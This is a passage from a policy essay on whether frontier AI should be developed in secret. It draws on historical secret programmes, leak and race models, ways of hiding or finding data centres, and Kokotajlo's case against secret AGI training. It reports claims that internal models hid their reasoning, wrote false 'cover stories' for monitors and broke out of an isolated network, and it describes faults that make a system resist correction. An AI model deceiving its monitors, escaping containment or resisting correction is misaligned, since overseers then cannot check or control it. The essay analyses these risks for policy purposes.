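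The Navy's safety record depends partly on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a seawater leak. The reactor shut down, and the crew could not restore power in time to save the submarine. The Navy does not count the sinking as a reactor accident, but it later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

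Many people credit the programme's internal discipline, which Admiral Hyman Rickover established during his more than 30 years in charge. One office is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, so it cannot easily pass a problem to another organisation. Operators study the physics behind their procedures. The office's own representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters, so its leaders can learn of problems by more than one route.

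In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* compared NASA with the naval programme. It praised the Navy's insistence on hearing minority opinions and noted that the programme's staff studied the earlier *Challenger* disaster. Some outside experts can also see the secret designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and its advisory committee have reviewed new naval reactors.

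Faults still occur. In 2014 the Navy announced that sailors at a training reactor in South Carolina had cheated on a qualification exam. The Navy found out because another sailor reported the cheating.

The Soviet navy is the closest available comparison. Its programme was at least as secret, but it had several fatal reactor accidents. Eight of the crew of the submarine K-19 died of radiation within weeks of a cooling failure in 1961, and an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed 10 people in 1985. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain either navy's record. But the two navies also differed in manufacturing quality, training and how fast they built submarines, so the comparison cannot show which of Rickover's practices mattered most. Outsiders also cannot see which faults the programme found and fixed, so they cannot tell what greater openness would have changed.

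### How much the cases can show

The table compares who was in a position to find a fault and what they did not cover.

| Case | Who checked | What the checks missed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | A few cleared physicists | Any public say in accepting the risk |
| RBMK reactors | Designers and a weak regulator | Whether operators understood the danger and anyone made the repairs |
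| Clipper chip | Five cleared experts, then Blaze | The panel postponed its review of the escrow system |
| Data Encryption Standard | IBM and the National Security Agency | An attack that an outsider published in 1993 |
| US naval reactors | The programme office and some outside regulators | Unknown |

These five cases are not a fair sample of secret programmes. Failures are probably over-represented, because disasters lead to inquiries that make files public, while a programme that quietly works may leave nothing for historians to study. But faults that never caused a public accident may still be secret, which would bias the sample the other way. Counting successes and failures would therefore give a misleading idea of how dangerous secrecy is.

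None of these cases shows how the same programme would have gone without secrecy. Open industries can fail in similar ways. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that this could be dangerous, but the company did not send its customers clear new instructions. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor from the same company, and about half the core melted. No secrecy law had stopped the company from warning them. The same ordinary neglect probably explains some of what went wrong between Leningrad and Chernobyl.

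AI models also have different kinds of faults. The Los Alamos physicists could calculate a limit on the worst case from known physical laws. Skipjack is short enough for one specialist to study every step, and it has one clear purpose. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can yet read them to predict how it will respond to every request. Its faults may appear only with unusual wording or in a task that the developers never tested. A small cleared group that can settle a narrow physics question may be much less able to find these faults.

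Rebecca Gibbons objects to nuclear comparisons more generally. Politicians and officials often use them. In 2025, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that a US president alone can order a nuclear launch, which kills people directly. The head of an AI company can also make a decision with enormous consequences, but the harm from releasing a model comes later, through what other people do with it. She cites two other experts who say nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a general technology that users can improve.

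Her objection is strongest for public models. A classified model has fewer users, and an agency can control who they are, so in that respect it is closer to a reactor. But its users can still give it new tasks every day, while a reactor has only a few uses. Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person. The ignition calculation raises a similar concern, even though the physicists got the answer right.

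The cases better support a narrower conclusion, that independent reviewers are more likely to find a serious fault if they can examine the whole system, have enough time and can choose their own questions. The Clipper panel had access to secrets but only a few weeks, and it confined its report to the cipher. Blaze had no access to the secret design, but he had a working device and could decide what to test. The Soviet reactors show that someone must also have the power to act on a warning and must explain it to the operators.

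For a classified language model, that would mean testing it with the documents, software and instructions its users have. Parts of the review could stay secret. Blaze published his finding without knowing how Skipjack worked, and the naval programme shows that a government can let outside specialists examine a secret design.

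## Whether a large AI project could be hidden, and from whom

The classified programmes known so far mostly adapt models that companies have already built. Some people expect or want the US government to go further and build AGI itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily, under arrangements like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, while Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. One of his main reasons is that a private company probably could not stop China's intelligence services from stealing the weights of such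 a model. So far the companies have not merged, and the closest official programme, the Genesis Mission, is a published plan for scientific research.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first priority among its 32 recommendations. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating, which puts a programme's orders ahead of a supplier's other work. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but offered no specific investment strategy. None of these measures requires secrecy, so the commission seems to have invoked the Manhattan Project mainly for its urgency and funding.

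The government might not need to nationalise anything to stop others from training a frontier model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. The government could in effect block other projects by taking most of the available computing power, but it could hardly do so quietly, because the companies' other customers would lose their access.

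Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned against an open bid for dominance in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a rival state would not accept a permanent disadvantage and would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and possibly later with strikes on data centres. If they are right, a government that wants to go ahead has a strong motive to hide the project.

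### Hiding a project and hiding its progress

Hiding the progress of a project this large is a separate problem from hiding its existence. A government may also hide from its own public something its rivals already know. The Soviet Union tracked American U-2 spy planes on radar from 1956 and complained privately, but most Americans learned of the flights only when a missile brought one down in 1960.

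| What the government hides | How a rival state could find out | How its own public could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The project's existence | Satellites, chip purchases, spies | Budgets, local reporting, leaks |
| The project's progress | Spies, intercepted messages, stolen files | Official announcements, released models, leaks |

A large AI project's progress is much easier to hide than its existence. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The public knew that OpenAI was building large models, but for those seven months could only guess what the newest one could do. A company eventually has to sell its models to pay for them, whereas a government project could keep its best model to itself for as long as Congress kept funding it.

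### Power, buildings and chips

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity. The developers of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, planned for about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which is enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips but less than 1% of the power planned for Abilene.

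Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. They can also use infrared images, since a building full of chips that run day and night may stay within a narrow temperature range, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Putting the site underground would not necessarily hide it, because intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction.

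Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, let alone a secret training run from a commercial one. A government could therefore use a company's existing site without changing how it looks from above. Investigators would have to look for implausible explanations of how the computers were used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

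A government could also spread the work over small sites. At the rate Koopmanschap and Barten give, 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts, so the project would need more than ten sites to keep each one below the satellite limit. Because the chips exchange data constantly during training, separating them tends to slow the work. Every extra site also needs its own staff, suppliers and power connection.

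Enough AI chips are in publicly unknown locations to supply a large hidden project. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used permits, company documents and satellite images to find large sites holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. A project with 100,000 chips would need only 3% of that remainder. Epoch's search was a public one that concentrated on large sites, and an intelligence agency could probably locate many more chips.

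New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips from the factory, but that finding existing ones would become impractical as the number needed for a dangerous model fell. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether states would agree to the inspections.

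Underwater data centres are a more exotic possibility, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors would struggle to find them. It is unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model in one, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

Researchers' silence or absence could also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on it in secret. Colleagues would notice if a few hundred well-known AI researchers left their jobs and moved to the same remote place. It might also be hard to persuade them to go. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers ordered to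 live in "rural North Dakota" would join a start-up instead. A project that left them in their usual offices would be less conspicuous. Silence also reveals less now than it did in 1942, because AI companies already publish little about their best models.

A rival with good satellites would probably know about a large new site but might not know what it was for. It would learn more from someone inside.

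### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that somebody inside exposes a secret, deliberately or by accident:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

L is the chance that the secret is exposed within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year. Grimes's lowest estimate of p was 4.09 in a million.

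Grimes's lower estimate is that each person who knows a secret has about a 4 in a million chance of leaking it in a given year. In his model, a project known to 5,000 people then has about a 2% chance of a leak in one year and about 6% over three years. For 125,000 people, close to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, the three-year chance is 70%. His higher estimate, 245 in a million, makes a leak much more likely.

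| People who know | Chance of exposure in three years, low p | Chance of exposure in three years, high p |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 88% |
| 125,000 | 70% | 95% |

The original paper contained a mathematical error. For secrets whose keepers gradually die, Grimes's curves showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. In March Grimes issued a *Correction* (2016), which adds up the risk over time as the number of keepers changes. When that number is constant, as in the table, the original formula stands.

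The formula also treats the chance of a leak in one year as if it were a rate, which the correction did not change. As a result, the figure for the first year can never exceed 63%, even if the whole world knows the secret. Counting each person's risk in each year separately would give 78% instead of 70% for the 125,000 people, but would make almost no difference for 5,000.

The value of p matters much more. Grimes estimated it from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed each secret had a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. For PRISM he used six years and 30,000 people, the agency's entire staff. But if only 300 of them knew about the programme, the same method gives a p about 100 times higher.

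Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to avoid exaggerating how often people leak. However, his choice of cases biases the estimate upward. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objected that all three secrets had come out, while nobody can collect data on secrets that are still safe. Grimes acknowledged the problem but thought his cautious headcounts more than made up for it. Three cases are too few to check this well.

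Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, doubts that a single probability of exposure, p, could fit cases as different as the Tuskegee study and PRISM. The Tuskegee researchers had published their results in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM. The people in a classified AI project would also differ from most conspirators. Many would believe the secrecy was legitimate, all would have passed a background check, and they could go to prison for leaking. Those conditions probably lower p, but nobody has measured by how much.

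N is also uncertain, because it should include only people who know enough to reveal the project. An electrician who wires a data centre may not know what it is for. Compartments reduce N further, and AI could too. If AI systems did most of the coding and experiments, a few hundred people might run a project that would once have needed thousands. At either value of p in the table, reducing N from 5,000 to 300 lowers the risk far more than any likely improvement in vetting would.

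Hagen also points out that a leak may not expose a secret, because people may ignore or disbelieve it. After years of exaggerated claims about AI, an engineer who announced that a hidden project had built AGI would need documents or a demonstration to persuade many people. The project might also need only a few years of secrecy to reach its goal.

### What Congress and Stalin knew

The United States hid the Manhattan Project from most Americans. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little about it, but the Soviet Union, then an American ally, learned a great deal.

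The atomic bomb cost about $2 billion, and the War Department hid the money inside larger budgets. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the project, and the leaders got the funds approved without telling other members what the money was for. A few senators learned of it in June. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, had asked about a huge plant being built in Washington state to make plutonium. Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

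In 1941, before the US Army took charge of the American work, Soviet intelligence learned of Britain's plans for an atomic bomb. It later had several sources at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Many historians think the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Stricter compartments at Los Alamos might have limited what the spies overheard, but Fuchs worked on the design himself.

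The Manhattan Project's secrecy survived many leaks at home, although in Grimes's model one leak is enough to end a secret. The Army's own history records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other leaks. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed a column about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico that named Oppenheimer and included some wrong guesses about the work. Few people followed it up, partly because American editors had agreed to voluntary wartime censorship. A government today could not count on the same restraint from the press, and even if it could, anyone can post a satellite photograph online.

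Spies would also gain more from an AI project. After Fuchs handed over his information, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb, which took four years. Someone who copied a model's weights could run it as soon as they had enough suitable computers. Tschirhart and Stockton describe state hacking groups with more than 1,000 staff, which could recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, or work out details of a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic signals. After Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve decisions about sensitive data. This makes it harder for one insider to steal data, but insiders can still describe what they know.

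A rival's intelligence service could know about a secret AGI project when most members of the legislature that paid for it do not.

### Does secrecy slow a race?

Hiding progress might slow a race, because a rival that cannot see how close it is to the leader may feel less pressure to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that partly supports this idea.

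In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

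In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting the safety level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the extra 1% risk of disaster in those races would lose it the same 0.005.

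If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. A team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, while one with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. The more capable team always wins, but when both are weak, the winner has taken a large risk. Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of disaster is one in three.

If everyone knows everything, the leader has to set its safety level, s, according to its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these two amounts are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.4 can keep a safety level of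 only 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake, and so runs a 60% risk of disaster. The average over all pairs is 42%.

The second row below uses the same equations for two less hostile teams in a race where cutting precautions gains more than skill does.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
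|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information raises the danger, and total ignorance is safest in both races. But a government cannot create total ignorance by classifying its work, because it still knows its own results. In 2013 developers arguably had little idea of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today they test their models constantly, so a secret project is closest to the case where each team knows only its own capability. Compared with full openness, this secrecy lowers the risk in the first race from 42% to 33% but raises it in the second from 67% to 78%.

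Openness is dangerous in this model because a team can respond to news about its rival only by changing its safety level. The runner-up can overtake at once by dropping precautions, so a leader with a small lead has to drop its own first. Real governments could use the same information to negotiate a pause, to see that they had more time than they thought, or to plan sabotage, but the model leaves these out. It also lets each team simply choose how safe to be, so it can't be used to test Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that secrecy makes a project worse at finding its own mistakes.

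The teams in the model also have accurate beliefs about the odds, even when they know nothing about a particular rival. Real governments often guess badly. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one before the war ended. The Allies confirmed this only in late 1944. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few. In both cases, the other side's secrecy made the United States race harder.

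Secrecy could also increase the enmity between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make trust harder to build, and in their model lower enmity always reduces the danger. In the first race, two secretive teams with an enmity of 1 have a 33% risk of disaster. If openness cut their enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 23%, even though each team could then see exactly how close the other was.

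## The argument that secret development is less safe

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company, used to think that openness about AGI would be dangerous. He feared it would start a race that the most reckless developer would win. In April 2025 he argued the opposite in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post for the forecasting group he runs. He wrote mainly about companies, though he expected the White House to join any successful project. Step by step, the argument is:

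1. For months, only a few people will know what the most capable AI systems can do.
2. Those few people will judge whether the systems are aligned.
3. A small, hurried group with an interest in the answer is likely to miss a serious fault.
4. Many outside researchers would catch more.
5. Rival states will learn the essentials anyway.
6. Secrecy therefore costs more safety than it buys.

Kokotajlo also concluded that even if the systems turned out to be aligned, the few people in charge of them would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

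### How long models stay inside a company

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. GPT-4, which OpenAI kept unreleased for about half a year, fits that range. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of a longer delay. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

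In 2026 Anthropic also kept some models from the general public. In April, its *System Card* (2026) described the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not put on general sale. An unofficial guide, *Overview*, calls this a first. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

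Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in the November article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. The article gives no dates or scores, so readers can't tell how many months ahead the unreleased models were.

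In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and four expected a public release.

There is therefore good evidence that companies have models for months before releasing them. But Kokotajlo's claim was about what outsiders know. They have known more than he feared, including that Model 2 exists, because the companies chose to tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems a company has.

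A gap of a few months would matter more if AI sped up AI research. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the computing. If AI assistance raised this to ninefold, a six-month gap would hide as much progress as a year brings at the old pace, because the square root of 9 is 3. This would double the rate of progress, although Stix and colleagues call it a tripling. If the rate did triple, algorithms would improve 27-fold a year, and a year's progress at the old pace would take four months.

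### A small group judging its own work

Kokotajlo expected a few dozen people to test the systems for alignment, and only company leaders and some White House officials to read their reports. In one of his examples, engineers could retrain a model to make its reasoning easier to monitor, but doing so would take a lot of time and money and leave the model weaker. The leaders would have to decide whether this was worth doing to guard against a danger they had seen no sign of.

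Kokotajlo divided alignment faults into those that lead a system to resist correction and those that do not. Developers can find and fix the second kind as they go. A single fault of the first kind could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its developers, because the system would try to hide the fault from them. Kokotajlo thought hurried development would probably produce several faults of the first kind.

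He also guessed at the chance of each type of failure, but his figures add up to only 95% and use two labels he never defines. He gave full alignment either a 35% or a 15% chance, depending on which label refers to it, so he thought failure more likely than success in either case.

Anthropic's current practice involves more people than he predicted. The company plans to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When it published the Mythos Preview report, it let its technical staff read the passages removed from the public version and planned to show them to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company still proposes the reviewers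 and makes the final decision about the model.

Even a large company can overlook a fault in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's disclosure, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a previous risk rating because of it. This is good evidence of that, but the fault was in the filters, not in the model's aims. Outside testers would also have had little chance of finding it, because it affected contractors' exchanges.

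A fault in a model's aims could be harder to detect. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, testers are losing the ability to check a model by reading its reasoning, which is one of their main tools. They are also running out of hard tests. According to the security blog, Anthropic's best tests of whether a model could automate AI research had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

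The evidence is mixed on whether leaders would let haste or self-interest sway them. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits above safety. Yet unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal model broke out of its isolated network. That breach was obvious, however, and Kokotajlo was worried about faults that nobody had noticed.

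### What outsiders can find without the weights

Kokotajlo estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for faults. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined this idea in 2017 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Secrecy stops outsiders from making a system more powerful as well as safer, but Bostrom suggested two reasons why they might contribute more to safety than to power. Developers soon learn whether their system works but get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking can distort their beliefs about safety more easily. Outsiders may also care more about safety than a developer who profits from performance. Openness might be worse for an exceptionally careful developer, because outsiders could dilute its focus on safety.

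How much it helps to have more people looking for faults depends on what outsiders can examine. Suppose each of 30 insiders has a 2% chance of finding a particular fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 45%. If 10,000 outsiders each have a 0.05% chance, the chance that at least one of them finds it is more than 99%. But if the fault appears only on the company's internal systems, outsiders without access to those systems cannot find it, however many there are.

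| What an outsider has | Faults they could find | Faults they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The published safety argument | Weak reasoning, missing tests | Anything the developer left out |
| Permission to question the model | Dangerous answers, ways round its refusals | Faults that appear only with internal tools and permissions |
| The model's reasoning, and permission to retrain a copy on the developer's computers | Hidden abilities, some causes of bad behaviour | Deception that leaves no trace in the reasoning |
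| The weights | Patterns inside the network that may reveal deception | Anything that current methods cannot interpret |

Outsiders can learn a good deal from a published document alone. Anthropic's August report allowed thezvi to point out a case in which AI agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and to criticise training methods that could teach a model to disguise its reasoning. He could do this only because the company had admitted to both.

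Outsiders who test a model also need access to the right version. Anthropic explained in June 2026 that its public model, Claude Fable 5, routes cyber requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and so performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on them. An outsider testing Fable 5's hacking skills would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. The related Mythos 5 scored far higher. Stix and colleagues add that companies experiment internally with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request. Kokotajlo therefore wanted researchers to have access to every model a company was still using internally.

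Some outsiders already have closer access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic (2025) on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic, METR also tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026 and agreed with the company that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. Such outside reviews make a self-serving mistake less likely, but a few invited testers provide much less scrutiny than thousands of independent ones would.

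Outsiders without access to the weights would probably catch many faults in a model's behaviour and in the developer's reasoning. Their advantage is much smaller in finding the hidden, strategic faults that worry Kokotajlo most. A model that can deceive 30 experts may also deceive 10,000, although a larger group would try more ways of catching it.

### What rivals would learn anyway

Kokotajlo argued that the Chinese government would find out about a secret AGI project even if the American public did not, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A rival could learn that a powerful system exists, learn how its developers built it, or obtain its weights, and some of these would help it more than others.

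The existence of a system is the hardest of these to hide, but knowing about it can still help a rival. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and withheld most of the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which achieved similar benchmark scores. OpenAI's announcement had shown every competitor that the approach worked, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much that helped the company.

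Methods can leak through spies, departing staff and published research. The Soviet Union got a detailed bomb design from Klaus Fuchs, so the historical comparison also supports Kokotajlo on this point. A stolen training method is less useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it. Kokotajlo wanted developers to protect their weights, and he did not claim that rivals would get them anyway.

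The argument is also weaker for rivals at home. A commenter on the forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. They thought disclosure would speed up competitors by showing them which research to pursue and by attracting investors. Competitors could also train their own models on the answers of any model they could query, a technique called distillation. Another reader replied that the industry and its investors mostly know what is going on already, while the public needs credible sources before it will act.

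The argument that secrecy is pointless because foreign spies will get the information anyway becomes weaker as a project's security improves. Rivals then learn less, so secrecy achieves more. Kokotajlo himself expected companies to improve their security.

### The case for secrecy

The opposing argument is strongest on the need to protect weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its filters and retrain it to answer dangerous requests, and the developer cannot undo the theft. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

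Publishing a safety argument carries a smaller risk of the same kind. The argument might explain which behaviour the monitors look for and which they tend to miss. Attackers could read it, and later models could be trained on it, because text on the internet often ends up in training data. A developer can withhold the most sensitive details, but outsiders then have less to check.

Bostrom objected to openness mainly because it makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, many developers will be near the front, and none can pause without losing the lead. He imagined a project that needs six months to add and test safety controls after the rest of the system is ready. A leader nine months ahead can do this work and still be first, but one only three months ahead cannot unless its rivals also wait. Openness also removes the option of using a safe system that performs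 worse, such as one that runs a hundred times more slowly.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one of them will be reckless. If each leading developer has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a more mixed result on whether rivals should know each other's progress.

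Bostrom did not recommend general secrecy. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good if it did not reveal too much else, and openness about a project's goals and governance was generally good. He expected openness about capabilities to help society prepare, but thought it might also intensify the race. He was most concerned about sharing code and scientific methods late in the race. Kokotajlo does not propose publishing the code or the weights, so the two disagree less than their conclusions on openness suggest. They differ mainly on how much a rival could learn from published test scores and from researchers who have used the model.

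### Would one secured project be more careful?

Bostrom's reasoning can support merging the leading developers into a single project. A coalition with a large lead would have time to test its system and could accept a slower, safer system. It could also spend more on protecting the weights than any single company could.

That argument supports having fewer competitors, which does not require secrecy about safety. A single project could still publish its test results and safety arguments. To make development safer, it would also have to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. A government that created the project to beat China might instead try to extend that lead, and the race with China would continue even though American companies had stopped competing with each other.

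A single project would also rely more on one group's judgement. If several companies train their own models, one company's researchers may notice a fault that another's have missed. Any fault in a single model would be present in every copy used by agencies and businesses.

In December 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, considered whether there should be only one Western AGI project. They found that the overall effects on racing and security were unclear. A single project would end competition within the United States but might alarm China into racing harder, and it could afford better security but would be a more tempting target for spies. They leaned against the idea, mainly because it would concentrate power.

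### Kokotajlo's middle position

Kokotajlo gave several reasons for changing his mind. He had thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but by 2025 he believed they were already racing about as hard as they could. He had also treated openness as a single scale running from total secrecy to publishing the weights and code. Finally, he had assumed the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first, but he now thought good people would also be tempted to abuse that much power.

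His first reason looks weaker in late 2026. OpenAI has paused its most advanced work, and its chief executive has publicly praised a proposal for industry-wide limits, according to Mills. Developers that can change their pace could still react to news about a rival, either by pausing together or by racing faster.

The other two reasons do not depend on how hard rivals are racing. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had already asked which aspects of AI development should be open and which closed. Kokotajlo's answer was to make capabilities and safety arguments public, let many researchers study the models, and keep the weights protected. He proposed that companies:

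- promise not to build AGI in secret, even if they could
- publish their best internal test scores once their models pass an agreed level
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers question their internal models under heavy monitoring
- publish a "safety case", a document arguing that a system is safe enough, and invite comments on it
- let employees criticise the safety case publicly without approval

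He said he was less confident in these proposals than in the argument behind them. He also accepted that the same small group would still make the decisions, though more people would take part in the debate.

A reader asked whether 10,000 researchers with access would misuse the models. Others replied that the company could limit how much each person used a model, monitor the exchanges automatically and have staff check about one in a thousand. These measures would probably stop most large-scale copying, but they would do less to stop a researcher who needed only one dangerous answer. Automatic monitors also have trouble telling a safety test from a real attempt to do harm.

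Anthropic has adopted part of this position by publishing test results for Mythos Preview and regular risk reports. The biggest remaining difference is in access, since no company has announced that it lets 10,000 outsiders use its strongest internal model.

Stix and colleagues recommend a narrower form of openness. They want companies to test models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend) before using them internally, and to set rules on which staff may use them and for what. A team and an oversight board would supervise that use. Companies would share the test results with selected people, including cleared staff and government agencies, and might get energy or better security from the government in return. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) similarly allows for public documents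 and private reports to regulators. These approaches would leak less information than Kokotajlo's, but would also forgo most of the extra brainpower he wanted.

### Power in a few hands

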